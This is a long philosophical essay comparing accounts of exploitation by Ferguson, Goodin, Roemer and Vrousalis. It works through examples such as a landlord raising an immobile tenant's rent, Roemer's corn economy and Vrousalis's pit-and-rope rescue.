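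A landlord lets identical flats at $950 a month. Every year he raises the rent by $50 for each tenant who has stayed, and when a tenant leaves he relets the flat at $950. He has never asked why some people stay. Most leave once the rent would go above $1,000, but one tenant uses a wheelchair and can't find another flat that she can get around in. After six years she pays $1,250. If she could have moved, she would have left when the others did, and he would never have asked her for more than $1,050. So he takes advantage of her lack of alternatives without knowing about it. He would do the same if pricing software applied the rule for him.

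A shop sells torches to everyone for $20. One night a woman whose car has broken down walks in, and nothing else is open for miles. She would have paid $60, but the shopkeeper charges her the usual $20. If another shop had been open she might have gone there, so her bad luck explains why he made the sale but not the price he charged. By the test, he doesn't take advantage of her, even if $20 is too much for a torch.

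It seems right to apply the test to the whole group whose weakness shaped the price. Suppose the shop owner settled on $20 years ago because most of his customers are stranded motorists, and he would charge $12 if they had a choice. Removing one woman's difficulty would not change the price, but removing everyone's would lower it by $8. If the test considered only one customer at a time, a seller could escape the accusation of exploitation by overcharging all his desperate customers equally.

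### Responding and knowing

Ferguson came close to this view in his thesis before he settled on awareness. He looked for a sense of "taking advantage" stricter than gaining from a deal, since both sides gain from an ordinary sale. One candidate was that the deal happens only because of the other person's weakness. For example, a factory owner can't pay more than $10 an hour without making a loss. A woman who used to earn $40 an hour loses her job through a violation of her rights and goes to work for him. She would have turned him down if she had not lost that job.

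Ferguson rejected this condition as too strict. Suppose the woman was already planning to do occasional work for the factory at $10, to earn some spending money. Before she starts, she loses her main job, and the owner, who knows she is desperate, cuts his offer to $5. He plainly takes advantage of her, although she would have worked for him anyway. Ferguson remarks that we are struck by how the owner adjusts his offer because her loss has given him more bargaining power.

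Ferguson argues that an owner actively takes advantage only by going ahead with the deal while correctly believing that it is unfair. An owner who makes the adjustment without this belief only receives the advantage.

The landlord doesn't fit this division, because he is unaware but not passive. He writes to the tenant every year to ask for another $50. A contributor to AskPhilosophers, a site that publishes philosophers' answers to questions from the public, gives a better example of passive profit. You enjoy the view from your living room because your neighbour wrongly believes the law forbids him to build a high-rise next door. You have done nothing to him, and the contributor thinks profiting this way is generally all right.

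Ferguson's later definition would probably cover the landlord, since a man who never asks why people stay may be at fault for not knowing. The two views disagree when he isn't at fault. Suppose he does ask, but the tenant is too proud to explain and tells him she loves the flat. He has no reason to suspect anything, and he keeps raising her rent. On Ferguson's definition he isn't exploiting her, but on the responsive view he is still taking advantage of her.

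The second verdict has some merit. The tenant can compare her rent with her neighbours' and estimate how much extra she pays because she can't move. She doesn't need to know what her landlord believes, whereas the people enslaved by Ferguson's sincere slaveholder would need to know his beliefs. And if the landlord learned the truth, he could hardly say that the extra $250 a month had nothing to do with him. The innocent Red could say something like this, because he would have bid the same $75 without the robbery.

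On the other side, "taking advantage" sounds like an accusation, and this landlord has done what a considerate person would do. Our reaction to him may also be unreliable. Ferguson cites experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, who found that people are much more likely to call a side effect intentional when they think it is bad. Someone who feels that the landlord exploits his tenant may be assuming, without realizing it, that on some level he meant to. The tenant still has a reason to ask for a lower rent, but the case is weaker evidence about what "exploit" means.

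### Goodin on playing for advantage

The political theorist Robert Goodin has an account of exploitation that allows for people like the landlord. In *Exploiting a Situation and Exploiting a Person* (1987), he says that we exploit a situation such as a concert when we hand out advertising fliers at the gate, which is an unusual use of a concert but needn't be wrong. Exploiting a person, however, involves using her unfairly and is always wrong to some degree.

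According to Ferguson, Goodin rejects several explanations of the unfairness. It can't be coercion, because then we couldn't tell exploitation from theft. It can't be a failure to give something back, because people who receive gifts don't exploit the givers. It can't be use without consent either, because we don't exploit a larger spectator at an outdoor event by sheltering from the sun in his shadow without asking.

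Goodin argues that exploiters are "playing for advantage" where they shouldn't be. He lists four kinds of people it is wrong to play against in this way: those who have given up playing for advantage themselves, those who are no match for us, those who can't play at all, and those whose grave misfortunes are the source of our advantage. He thinks that playing for advantage against any of them violates a duty to protect the vulnerable.

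"Playing" suggests something deliberate, but Goodin says exploitation can be unintentional. Both can be true if a person can intend to play without noticing whom he is playing against. The landlord treats each yearly letter as a move in a bargaining game. Most of his tenants can respond by leaving, but he hasn't noticed that one of them can't. The shopkeeper with the torches, by contrast, isn't playing against his customer at all.

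An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes four conditions that Goodin says make a dependency exploitable. The relationship is unequal, the weaker party needs what the stronger one supplies, she depends on him in particular for it, and he can decide whether and how to supply it. The tenant in the wheelchair meets all four, and so does the stranded motorist, who needs a torch and can get one only from a man free to charge what he likes. These conditions identify people who could be exploited, but Goodin adds that the stronger party must also use his bargaining power to get something. One way to tell whether he has is to ask whether her weakness affected the terms.

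Goodin also holds that it doesn't matter how the weaker person became vulnerable. Ferguson objects to this in *Exploitation and Disadvantage* (2015). If the stronger party must hold back no matter what caused the other's disadvantage, people can take risks and leave the stronger party to carry part of the burden. For example, a tenant could take advantage of her landlord's duty not to exploit her by gambling away her savings, knowing that no other landlord will then accept her and that her own may not raise the rent of someone who can't leave. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a possible compromise, in which the stronger party may gain from a weakness the other brought on herself, but only within limits.

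### Unintended manipulation

Goodin uses intent to distinguish exploitation from manipulation. In his view, manipulation is intentional, involves concealment or deception, and goes against what the other person would want. Exploitation may also go against what the other person would want, but people can exploit others openly and without meaning to.

Manipulation may not always need intent. Imagine a father who goes silent and takes to his bed whenever his grown-up daughter talks about moving abroad. Each time, she feels guilty and drops the plan, and he recovers. He has never decided to influence her and would be hurt by the suggestion that he had. But if she stopped giving in, he would stop taking to his bed. Many people would say he manipulates her. They would be much less likely to say so if he instead had migraines that came on whatever she did, even if these also kept her at home.

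The two fathers differ much as the landlord and the shopkeeper do. The sulking father behaves as he does because it works on her, and the landlord asks for more because his tenant keeps paying. This suggests that responsiveness can help distinguish something a person does to someone from something that merely happens to her, a distinction people usually draw by looking at intent.

Manipulation is an imperfect comparison, though, because manipulating someone means steering her, and that seems to require an aim. A critic could therefore insist that the father has a half-hidden one. This is less of a problem for exploitation, which depends on who gains and how. The landlord can gain from his tenant's immobility without trying to change her mind about anything. So Goodin could be right that manipulation requires intent and exploitation doesn't. If he is wrong about manipulation, the case for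 unintended exploitation is easier to make.

### Supply and demand

The most obvious objection is that the test counts ordinary trade as taking advantage of weakness. Prices tend to rise when people need things more, and needing something is a kind of weakness. John Locke's tract *Venditio*, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of two ships carrying corn, one to Dunkirk, which is close to famine, and one to Ostend, where conditions are normal. Locke thought the merchant could justly charge much more at Dunkirk, provided that people could afford it. If he sold cheaply, speculators would buy the corn and resell it at the high price. And merchants who couldn't use good markets to make up for bad ones would soon go out of business. But the price at Dunkirk would be lower without the famine, so by the test the merchant takes advantage of the hungry.

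Locke did condemn a seller who charges the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally costs 100. He thought a fair price could reflect scarcity in the whole market, but not one buyer's distress. The landlord is like the anchor seller, because new tenants pay $950 for the same flat. Locke's distinction is less helpful with the shop, whose owner charges all his stranded customers a high price, since that is the going price there. Thomas Aquinas had already held that using a temporary monopoly to charge an excessive price was unjust, which seems closer to what is wrong with the shop.

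A defender of the test can reply that it explains only what taking advantage is. Exploitation is taking *unfair* advantage, so the price must also be unfair. A woman who has forgotten her lunch will pay more than usual for a sandwich, and a seller who charges her a little extra responds to her hunger without treating her unfairly. If a famine price is fair, the merchant at Dunkirk doesn't exploit anyone either. This reply leaves a lot for a theory of fairness to settle, but so does Ferguson's definition. The test still helps with his scope problem, since a fixed bus fare doesn't vary with need and so isn't exploitative even when it is unfair. But the many unfair prices that do vary with need would all count as exploitative.

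A weaker party may get worse terms for an innocent reason. A lender may charge a borrower without savings a higher rate because she is more likely to default. He would lower the rate if she had savings, but the extra interest may only cover his expected losses. To tell whether he is taking advantage of her weakness, we should therefore imagine that she could borrow elsewhere while the cost of lending to her stayed the same. If the rate would then fall, he was charging her more because she had no alternative.

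It also matters which weaknesses count. Suppose another of the landlord's tenants pays $1,250 because she likes the view, and could easily move. Valdman (2009), in *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation*, holds that wrongful exploitation means extracting excessive benefits from someone who can't reasonably refuse the offer, which would separate this tenant from the one in the wheelchair. Liberto (2014), in *Exploitation and the Vulnerability Clause*, argues that this condition is too narrow and Wertheimer's is too broad. She draws on the feminist philosopher Marilyn Frye, who compared oppression to a birdcage, in which no single wire would stop the bird from leaving but all of them together do. Similarly, stairs, narrow doors and a shortage of adapted flats together keep the tenant in the wheelchair where she is, and her landlord controls almost none of this. Valdman's and Liberto's conditions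 both concern the weaker person's situation, so someone could add either to the test without deciding what the stronger party has to know.

### Profit without response

The test may also miss some exploitation, because it covers only the terms of a deal and ignores other ways of gaining from a weakness. Often this seems an advantage. Allen Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, thinks that to exploit a person is to use her by taking advantage of a vulnerability. One objection to his view and Goodin's is that they count too many people as exploiters. Vrousalis points out that rich surgeons and gardeners benefit from the poor state of his liver and his patio without necessarily exploiting him. A surgeon who charges everyone the same passes the test, since the patient's illness brings her the work but doesn't raise her fee. Zwolinski's contractor also passes, because he charges the normal price to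 rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down. He profits from an injustice, but Zwolinski thinks it clear that he doesn't exploit the owner.

Sometimes a weakness explains only why the weaker person accepts an offer. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, discusses an example in which a man called John is about to leave the country and sells something to a friend for €150. John knows he could get far more but just wants to be rid of it. Danaher follows the bioethicist Stephen Wilkinson in holding that it always matters why a seller took a low offer, and John's reasons make it hard to call the sale exploitation. But suppose John needs cash for medicine, and his friend would have offered €150 whether or not he did. The test gives the same answer because the friend's offer hasn't changed, though people who thought the original sale harmless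 may now have doubts.

These doubts are stronger if the friend knows about the medicine. Or suppose a man thinks his bottled water is worth $1,000 and asks that price wherever he goes. He meets the lost hiker, sees that she will die without water, and asks for his usual $1,000. He hasn't set his price in response to her thirst, so by the test he takes no advantage of her, which is very hard to believe. Under Ferguson's definition, he exploits her if he realises, or should realise, that his gain wrongs her. A theory that condemns both him and the landlord whose tenant hid her difficulty would have to count either responding to a weakness or knowingly profiting from it as taking advantage of it. Even that theory would leave out Vrousalis's coat buyer if he would have offered just as little to a man who wasn't poor.

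## Roemer: exploitation as a property of a whole economy

The economist John Roemer looks for exploitation in who owned what before anyone made a deal, whereas Steiner, Ferguson and Goodin all look for it in what one party to a deal does to the other. On Roemer's theory, a person can be exploited without working for anyone.

### Marx's unpaid hours

Roemer started from Karl Marx, who divided the working day under capitalism into two parts. In one, a worker makes goods worth as much as her wages. In the other, she makes goods whose value her employer keeps. Marx's followers call this unpaid work surplus labour. A feudal serf could see his surplus labour because he did it for his lord and the rest of his work for himself, but a factory worker seems to be paid for the whole day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in Marx's view, she accepts these terms because she owns no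 land or machines and would otherwise starve. Marx measured surplus labour with the labour theory of value, according to which a thing's value depends on the labour needed to produce it. Economists have largely abandoned that theory.

Roemer wanted to know which features of an economy produce surplus labour. He built simple models and removed one feature at a time to see whether surplus labour remained.

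### An economy that runs on corn

Roemer's *A General Theory of Exploitation and Class* (1982) describes a society that produces only corn. Everyone needs one bushel a week, and there are two ways to get it. On what we can call the farm, 6 days' work yields a bushel without any seed. In the factory, 3 days' work turns one bushel of seed into two, which leaves one to eat after replacing the seed. Roemer doesn't specify the population, so we will assume 1,000 people with 500 bushels of seed between them.

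If they share the seed equally, everyone has half a bushel. Each person uses it in 1.5 days of factory work, which yields half a bushel to eat, and gets the other half from 3 days on the farm, so everyone works 4.5 days.

Suppose that 5 people own all the seed, 100 bushels each. The other 995 can farm or work for the owners. An owner who offered a bushel for less than 6 days' work would have far more applicants than seed, so competition for jobs keeps the working week at 6 days. In that time, a hired worker uses 2 bushels of seed, replaces them and produces another 2, of which she gets one. There is enough seed for 250 workers. The owners therefore make 250 bushels a week, or 50 each, without working. The other 745 people farm. All 995 work 6 days for their bushel, which is 1.5 days more than under equal sharing.

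Roemer stresses that this result involves no coercion or cheating. The owners needn't want anyone to work longer, and they may think a bushel for 6 days is a fair wage, since it is what people earn on the farm. An owner who offered better terms would help only the people he hired.

### Why the employer drops out

Roemer's corn economy suggests that exploitation doesn't require employment and that employment doesn't always involve exploitation. Marxists have often thought that exploitation happens at work, where an employer gets more labour out of people than he pays for.

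Roemer doesn't think wage labour is enough for exploitation. He points out that people might still hire each other in the economy where everyone has half a bushel of seed. Some could work 4.5 days in the factory, partly with other people's seed, at the same wage the 5 owners pay, a bushel for 6 days. Their employers could work 4.5 days on the farm, grow three quarters of a bushel and get the last quarter as profit. This society has employers, wages and profits, and it differs from the one with 5 owners only in who owns the seed. But everyone works 4.5 days for one bushel, so Roemer thinks that nobody is exploited.

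To see that employment isn't necessary, suppose the law forbids it and the 5 owners lend out their seed instead. A woman borrows 2 bushels, works 6 days in the factory and harvests 4. She returns the 2 she borrowed, pays 1 in interest and keeps 1. She has no boss, but she works just as long for her bushel as the hired worker did. Roemer proves a general version of this, the Isomorphism Theorem. In his models, a market for loans produces the same classes and the same working hours as a market for labour.

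He finds the same pattern where people neither hire nor lend but only trade what they make. Richer producers can afford methods that save labour, so they work less to earn a living. Roemer (1986), in *Analytical Marxism*, imagines an economy of two such producers, Mr i, who works longer than the average time needed to live, and Ms j, who works less. If she killed him, took his property and produced everything herself, she would have to work the average time. So she gains from his presence, although each runs a separate workshop. Roemer concludes that the main causes of exploitation are competitive markets and the unequal ownership of productive property.

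### Leaving with a fair share

Roemer eventually stopped defining exploitation by hours of labour. He instead imagines a group leaving the economy with its members' own labour and skills and an equal share, per head, of society's productive property. The group is exploited if leaving would make it better off and the people left behind worse off.

Suppose the 995 people without seed leave together. They take 497.5 bushels and work 4.5 days a week instead of 6. The owners are left with 2.5 bushels and nobody to hire, so they also have to work 4.5 days instead of none. The 995 are better off and the owners are worse off, so both conditions hold and the 995 are exploited.

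But 745 of them are farmers. In a footnote, Roemer asks whether they are exploited and leaves the question aside. By his test, they are. A farmer who works alone, eats everything he grows and has never met an owner would gain by leaving with his half bushel of seed, because he would work 1.5 fewer days a week. The rest of society would lose, because the owners would no longer get the profit on that seed, which is a quarter of a bushel.

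We can use the same test for other kinds of exploitation by changing what the group takes with it. A group of serfs is feudally exploited if its members would do better by leaving with only what they already own, free of their duties to the lord. For what Roemer calls socialist exploitation, the group also takes an equal share of everyone's skills, so people with ordinary abilities may be exploited even where nobody owns a factory privately. In each case, the choice of share depends on a view about what people are entitled to. Roemer considers it an advantage that the test makes this view explicit.

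The test also avoids an odd result of counting labour. A highly skilled person who sells a lot of labour may contribute more labour than went into the goods she receives, and so count as exploited even though she is rich. But if she owns more than an average share of productive property, she would lose by leaving with only an average share, so by the test she isn't exploited.

The test doesn't account for incentives, however. If skilled people earned no more than others, they might not bother to train, and everyone might end up poorer. Roemer calls exploitation "socially necessary" when ending it would make the exploited worse off. He still considers it exploitation, but thinks demanding its end in such conditions would be utopian.

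### The industrious and the lazy

The withdrawal test gives a strange answer about people who have nothing to do with each other. Suppose two valleys each have 500 people who farm 6 days a week without any seed. The people in one valley are industrious and also farm on the seventh day. Each saves a sixth of a bushel a week, so after six weeks each has a bushel of seed and needs to work only 3 days a week in the factory. The people in the other valley are lazy and rest on the seventh day, so they go on working 6 days. The valleys don't trade or know about each other.

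If the lazy left with an equal share of all the seed, they would work 4.5 days instead of 6, and the industrious would work 4.5 instead of 3. By the test, the lazy are therefore exploited, which is very hard to believe.

Roemer holds that someone who gets rich through thrift or skill can still exploit others by owning more than an equal share, so he can't reply that the industrious people deserve their seed because they worked for it. A better reply is that the two groups have no contact. The economist Marc Fleurbaey reports that Roemer added the condition that the exploiting group must dominate the other in some relationship, for example by hiring its members and directing their work.

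This gives the right answer about the valleys, but it looks ad hoc. The original conditions are about property and don't explain why it should matter who gives the orders. If domination means directing someone's work, the condition also excludes the borrower, the lone farmer and Mr i, whose cases were supposed to show that exploitation doesn't need an employer. Vrousalis avoids the complaint by building his definition around domination.

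Roemer's story about Mr i and Ms j suggests we could also separate the cases by asking whether the better-off group would lose if the other group disappeared. If the lazy valley vanished, the industrious people would still work 3 days a week. But if the 745 farmers vanished, the owners would lose people willing to work 6 days for a bushel. They would have to compete for the 250 remaining workers, and the working week could fall to 3 days, at which point the owners would make no profit. So the owners gain from the farmers, even though they never take any of the farmers' corn.

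But the owners gain only from the farmers as a group. If one farmer disappeared, 744 others would still be ready to take a job, and the owners would gain just as much. This makes it easier to say that the owners exploit the farmers than that any owner exploits a particular farmer.

### Comparing shares of work and income

In *Should Marxists be Interested in Exploitation?* (1985), Roemer proposes that we think of exploitation as the result of an unjust distribution of productive property instead of as an unequal exchange of labour. The central question is then which distributions are unjust.

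Other economists continued to measure labour, which is difficult. A bushel takes 3 days to produce in the factory and 6 on the farm, so it isn't obvious how much labour a bushel contains. *Profits and Exploitation* (Yoshihara and Veneziani 2011) examines the two main definitions of exploitation, one by Michio Morishima and one by Roemer. Marxist economists had believed that exploitation exists under these definitions exactly when profits are positive. Yoshihara and Veneziani show that this fails in more general models of production, and propose a new definition for which it holds.

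The two economists had already published a simple measure of exploitation in 2009, which Fleurbaey describes. By this measure, a person is exploited if her share of all the work done in the economy is larger than her share of its total income. This means she earns less per day of work than an average day's work produces.

In the economy with 5 owners, the 995 others do all the work, 5,970 days a week between them. After replacing the seed, the factory produces 500 bushels and the farm 745, or 1,245 in total. The 995 get 995 bushels, about 80% of the income. An average day's work produces about 0.21 bushels, and they get about 0.17 for it. So they are all exploited, including the farmers, who keep everything they grow. If there were plenty of seed for everyone, the working week would be 3 days, the owners would make no profit, and a day's pay would equal a day's average product.

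Definitions like this one are non-relational, because they assess each person's balance with the rest of society. Fleurbaey points out that this balance can hide what happens in particular dealings, since an employer could underpay some of his workers and overpay others. A shopkeeper may work 70 hours a week for very little and still underpay her assistant. Both may count as exploited, but the balance doesn't show that the assistant has a complaint against the shopkeeper. Fleurbaey therefore looks for definitions that let us say that one person exploits another.

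### Exploited, but by whom?

Giving up the question "by whom?" has one advantage, which is that people can't escape the charge of exploitation by rearranging their business. An owner who dismisses his workers and lends them seed on the same terms is still an exploiter. So is an owner who has never thought about where his corn comes from, because Roemer's test doesn't refer to anyone's beliefs or aims.

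It also draws attention to people other remedies would miss. A law limiting the hired workers' week to 4.5 days for the same pay would allow the owners to hire about 333 people, but the remaining 662 would still work 6 days on the farm. Sharing out the seed would help them all.

On this account, we lose a clear idea of who should do what. If I exploit you by overcharging you, I can stop by charging less, but it isn't clear what an owner in the corn economy should stop doing. If he stops hiring, his workers go back to the farm and still work 6 days. He could give away his 100 bushels, which would let 200 people work 4.5 days a week, but no one else would be better off. Only the 5 owners together, or a government, could give everyone the shorter week. The lone farmer can't point to anything an owner has done to him, only to what the owners have and he lacks. His complaint sounds more like an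 objection to an unfair distribution of property, and some philosophers think it is only that. In his 1985 proposal, Roemer comes close to agreeing with them, though he still uses the word "exploitation" for what follows from such a distribution.

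## Vrousalis: exploitation as enrichment through domination

For Vrousalis, an exploiter is someone who enriches himself by dominating another person. He rejects Roemer's conclusion that exploitation is a matter of who owns what. In his view, people who complain of exploitation are complaining about whom they serve and why. He has worked on this idea since 2013, and his requirements for the exploiter's state of mind have varied.

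### The pit and the rope

In his 2013 article, Vrousalis argues that A exploits B if and only if they stand in a systematic relationship in which A uses B's vulnerability to get a net benefit from B. A and B may be individuals or groups.

To use something, in this sense, is to treat it as a means. A footballer who keeps taking the ball from an opponent who dribbles badly is using a weakness, but he isn't exploiting his opponent. Using a feature of a person counts as exploiting him only when that feature matters enough to who he is or what he does.

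Someone is vulnerable if they run a substantial risk of a significant loss. Villagers who live below a volcano are vulnerable whether or not anyone else is around, and Vrousalis calls this absolute vulnerability. He contrasts it with relational vulnerability by imagining people stuck at different depths in a pit with frequent mudslides. The deeper a man is, the worse the mud will hit him, but we can describe his danger fully without mentioning anyone else. Now suppose a woman higher up has a rope and could easily throw it to him. Whether the mud hits him depends on her choice, so he is relationally vulnerable to her as well as vulnerable to the mud. This is true even though she didn't put him in the pit and may not want the power she has over him.

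Vrousalis's conditions for relational vulnerability are close to Goodin's conditions for an exploitable dependency. But Vrousalis denies that the wrong of exploitation is a failure to protect the vulnerable, because one can protect people by exploiting them. If a killer is after you and you will be safe only inside my factory, I protect you by hiring you on a sweatshop contract.

Vrousalis doesn't explain what makes a relationship systematic. It can't require repeated dealings between A and B, because he counts the man who buys a coat cheaply from a hungry seller as an exploiter after a single sale. He may be tying exploitation to lasting positions, such as owner and worker, but then it is hard to see how the coat sale qualifies.

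### From using a weakness to dominating a person

Trust and love make people easy to take advantage of, but a world without them would be worse, so we wouldn't want to prevent every use of vulnerability by making people less vulnerable. Vrousalis therefore concentrates on economic vulnerability, which comes from a person's position in the ownership of productive property. If you own the only well and I need water, I am economically vulnerable to you. Someone who makes ten chairs and has to hand over four because of such vulnerability is economically exploited, but she wouldn't be if she gave them away freely.

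He argues from this definition to domination in five steps:

1. An economic exploiter uses someone's economic vulnerability to take some of the fruits of her labour.
2. Her vulnerability consists in the power that other people's wealth gives them over her, so he takes advantage of that power.
3. Taking the fruits of her labour makes him richer.
4. People who enrich themselves by using someone's vulnerability treat that person with disrespect.
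5. To take advantage of power over someone in a disrespectful way, within a systematic relationship, is to dominate her.

If all this is right, economic exploiters always dominate the people they exploit. Parents have power over their children without dominating them, so the conclusion depends on the claim about disrespect. Vrousalis says that he can't prove this claim directly. He appeals to stories such as Dickens's *Oliver Twist*, Zola's *Germinal* and David Lynch's film *The Elephant Man*, and suggests that they appal us because people in them treat another person's weakness as a chance to get rich. But these stories also contain a lot of cruelty, so they give us little evidence about a polite employer who pays low wages.

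People who own less are also probably not all vulnerable in the ordinary sense. Vrousalis discusses an example adapted from Roemer in which two people own plots of land that give each of them a decent living without any work. A's land becomes far more productive if someone works on it. A hires B, who ends up a little better off, while A becomes much richer without working. Vrousalis calls this exploitation, though B could turn the offer down and still live decently. He also accepts that very rich capitalists can exploit merely rich ones, so "vulnerable" in his account means little more than "having substantially less".

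### Reasons one could give openly

Vrousalis can include the polite employer because he defines respect by what A could justify to B, rather than by feelings or manners. A's conduct is respectful if, in an imagined discussion with B, he could offer the considerations behind it as a justification without having any reason to feel shame or guilt. The man at the edge of the pit could hardly tell the man at the bottom that a rescue would involve no sacrifice, but that he will have to work in a sweatshop because he has no choice.

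The answer depends on the relation between A and B, whatever A intended. Even if an employer has never asked himself why his staff accept such low pay, we can ask whether he could tell them to their faces that he pays so little because they have nowhere else to go. So it isn't a problem for Vrousalis that people in the mug survey cared little about the seller's attitude, because a pleasant seller can still have no justification he could decently give.

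The coat buyer is harder to judge. He takes a hungry man for an eccentric millionaire and thinks the man won't miss the money. He could say this to a real millionaire without shame. He would be ashamed to say that he got the coat cheaply because its owner needed to eat, but that isn't why he made the offer. He isn't disrespectful if we judge his actual reason, but he may be if we judge the facts that made the deal possible. On the second view, though, it is odd to say that he expresses any attitude towards the seller's hunger, since he doesn't know about it.

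Saying that he *uses* the hunger raises a similar problem. People can use things without knowing what they are. If I prop a door open with an old book that turns out to be a valuable first edition, I have used a first edition. But the buyer uses the seller's willingness to part with the coat for very little, and hunger is the cause of that willingness. If I cross a river on a tree that a storm has blown down, I use the tree, and it would be strange to say that I use the storm. It would be less strange if I had gone looking for fallen trees because there had been a storm.

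This suggests that someone who uses another person's vulnerability must either know about it or respond to it, as the landlord did when he kept raising the rent of a tenant who couldn't move. The coat buyer does neither. Vrousalis could say that profiting from the hunger is enough, but he denies that surgeons exploit him just because they profit from the state of his liver. His claim that exploitation can be unintentional is plausible for the employer who has never thought about his workers' options, but buying the coat is a poor example of it.

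### Three thugs

Vrousalis argues that an employer can dominate a worker, even though workers can usually leave, by taking advantage of the power that employers have as a class. He gives the example of a man facing three thugs. None of them could beat the man alone, but all three together could, and everyone knows this. One thug demands the man's money, gets it and runs away without sharing it. That thug has dominated the man, though he couldn't have done it without the other two.

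In Roemer's corn economy, this identifies who exploits a hired worker. She could leave her employer for one of the other four owners, but they all offer a bushel for 6 days' work, and she has no seed of her own. The five owners share the power that keeps her working, and her employer takes advantage of it. The theory still doesn't identify an exploiter of the lone farmer, because nobody takes any of what he grows. Vrousalis's theory therefore identifies exploiters better than Roemer's but covers fewer of the people who are badly off.

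The comparison between thugs and employers isn't exact, because the other two thugs would help if the man resisted, whereas rival employers try to hire each other's workers. Vrousalis says a class can dominate people in this way only if its members have common interests and some means of keeping individuals in line, and he thinks the state is one such means under capitalism. That makes sense if the power is power over property, since the police will protect any owner's seed. But it also makes the employer much less like a thug, because an owner can rely on property law all his life without thinking about it, while the thug has to know that his friends are there.

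### Can exploitation be fair?

Vrousalis's main example against Roemer is Rescuer, the case of the man who finds someone in a pit and demands a million euros or a sweatshop contract in return for rescue. Vrousalis takes Roemer to hold that exploitation requires an unjust distribution, one that leaves some people worse off through no choice or fault of their own. But the man in the pit may have started out with as much as everyone else and chosen not to buy cheap insurance against falling into pits. Or he may have eaten his way to the bottom of an enormous ice cream cone. In either case, the rescuer would still be exploiting him.

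In Vrousalis's next example, Ant works all summer while Grasshopper sings, and in winter Grasshopper needs shelter. If Ant does nothing, Ant's well-being is 10 and Grasshopper's is 1. If Ant shelters him for free, they have 10 and 3. If Ant demands a sweatshop contract in return for shelter, they have 12 and 2. Vrousalis thinks the contract is morally worse than free shelter, whether or not Ant has to help. But Roemer, as Vrousalis presents him, cannot object to it, because Grasshopper is responsible for his own need. For the same reason, this Roemer could not call capitalism exploitative if it had come about because hard-working people saved up and hired everyone else.

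This is a strong objection to the view that people can't be exploited if their need is their own fault. It isn't clear that Roemer's withdrawal test implies that view. The test is whether Grasshopper would gain by leaving with an equal share of the property, and he would, however lazy he has been. Vrousalis treats the difference between equal shares and shares that reflect responsibility as a matter of terminology, but here it changes the result of the test.

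He also concludes more generally that exploitation can be fair. He argues that three claims can't all be true: that exploitation means taking unfair advantage, that unfairness is inequality for which people aren't responsible, and that any material inequality can give rise to exploitation. He rejects the first, but one could instead reject the second. A million euros for throwing someone a rope seems an unfair price however they got into the pit, and nobody would pay it in Wertheimer's competitive market. Rescuer shows that exploitation can arise from a fair starting point, but not that a deal on fair terms can be exploitative.

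To test that, we have to make the terms fair. Suppose the rescuer asks for 20 euros, which covers his trouble and leaves him a small profit. He is still using the man's vulnerability for a net benefit, so the rescuer exploits him by the 2013 definition. Most people would probably think the rescuer is slightly mean at worst.

An example of Roemer's is more helpful to Vrousalis. Robinson has more capital than Friday. Without trade, Robinson has to work 8 hours to satisfy his needs and Friday 16. With trade, Robinson works 4 hours and Friday 12. Roemer and Vrousalis agree that Robinson exploits Friday, because he uses his wealth to get Friday to work for him. Yet each of them saves 4 hours, so they divide the gains from trade equally. If this is exploitation, an equal division of the gains doesn't rule it out. But those who think Robinson's larger share of capital is unjust may say that the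 unfairness is in the distribution of capital, not in the trade, and those who don't may deny that he exploits Friday.

Roemer used such examples to argue that domination can't explain exploitation. Robinson doesn't give Friday orders the way a boss would. The other kind of domination Roemer recognised is the enforcement of property rights, and he thought our interest in this was really an interest in who owns what. Vrousalis replies that these aren't the only kinds. Robinson dominates Friday by using his lack of capital to get him to do what he wouldn't otherwise do. Domination also doesn't have to come from an unjust distribution of property. In another example, identical twins with equal possessions freely agree to toss a coin, and the loser becomes the winner's slave for life.

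Ferguson no longer thinks unfairness is the main thing wrong with exploitation either, but he attributes the rest of the wrong to defective consent. Vrousalis, however, thinks people can dominate those who have consented, as the twins did.

### The dividend of servitude

In *How exploiters dominate*, Vrousalis (2019) changes both halves of the theory. He now describes exploitation as a dividend of servitude, the benefit powerful people get by turning vulnerable people into their servants. In a new version of the pit, A offers to rescue B if she works for him for $2 a day for the rest of her life, and C offers the same for $1 a day. B takes A's offer. She is better off than in the pit and had a choice of masters, but she is still A's servant.

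Economic exploitation now requires that B do more work for A than A does for her. Vrousalis imagines a billionaire who offers someone on a median wage $1,000,000 to sleep with him. At about $70 of output per hour, the money represents about 14,000 hours of average work, while she works perhaps 8. He may therefore dominate her without exploiting her, at least if he earned the money by his own labour. One billionaire can also exploit another. If Mark Zuckerberg gets Bill Gates to mow his lawn for a year by agreeing not to reveal a secret, Zuckerberg exploits him, even though Gates is never in need.

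On the new account of domination, which doesn't mention disrespect, A dominates B if he gets her to treat his power over her as her reason for doing what he wants. A doctor has power over a patient, but when things go well the patient takes the medicine because it will make her better. A traveller gives a highwayman his purse only because the highwayman has a gun. In *Domination as Disempowering Power*, Vrousalis draws a similar line between parents, doctors and teachers on one side and robbers, pimps and drug-pushers on the other.

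Vrousalis applies the distinction to a cook whose boss tells her to make an omelette with mushrooms, not tomatoes. If the boss owns the cookshop, she obeys because he could raise her wages or fire her. He then imagines an economy in which firms compete but taxes share out their profits equally. There, the same instruction conveys that tomatoes would waste resources, a reason she could accept without fearing anyone.

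### Does the newer account ask more of the exploiter?

A highwayman has to want something from the traveller. Vrousalis accordingly says that domination depends on the dominator's dispositions, particularly a disposition to make others act because of his power. He goes further when discussing the pit, saying that A knows what her offer does to B and "culpably uses her power to bring it about". He also says that owners use their power deliberately, since nobody makes a profit by fluke.

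This is more than Vrousalis required in 2013. The coat buyer has no disposition to make the seller act because of the buyer's power. He thinks the seller is a rich man who doesn't care about prices. Vrousalis doesn't retract the example, but it doesn't fit his newer account.

Even so, an exploiter needn't intend to dominate anyone or believe that he is doing wrong. In a footnote, Vrousalis imagines a kind capitalist who gives all her profits to charity, and says her intentions are irrelevant because competition still disposes her to get as much work as she can out of her employees. She meets the condition about power whatever she thinks of herself, whereas under Ferguson's definition we would have to ask what she believes, or ought to believe, about her profits. Whether she also exploits her workers is less clear. Vrousalis measures what people receive by what they consume, so if she lives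 on her own earnings and gives the rest away, she may consume no more labour than she contributes, and thus dominate her workers without getting the dividend.

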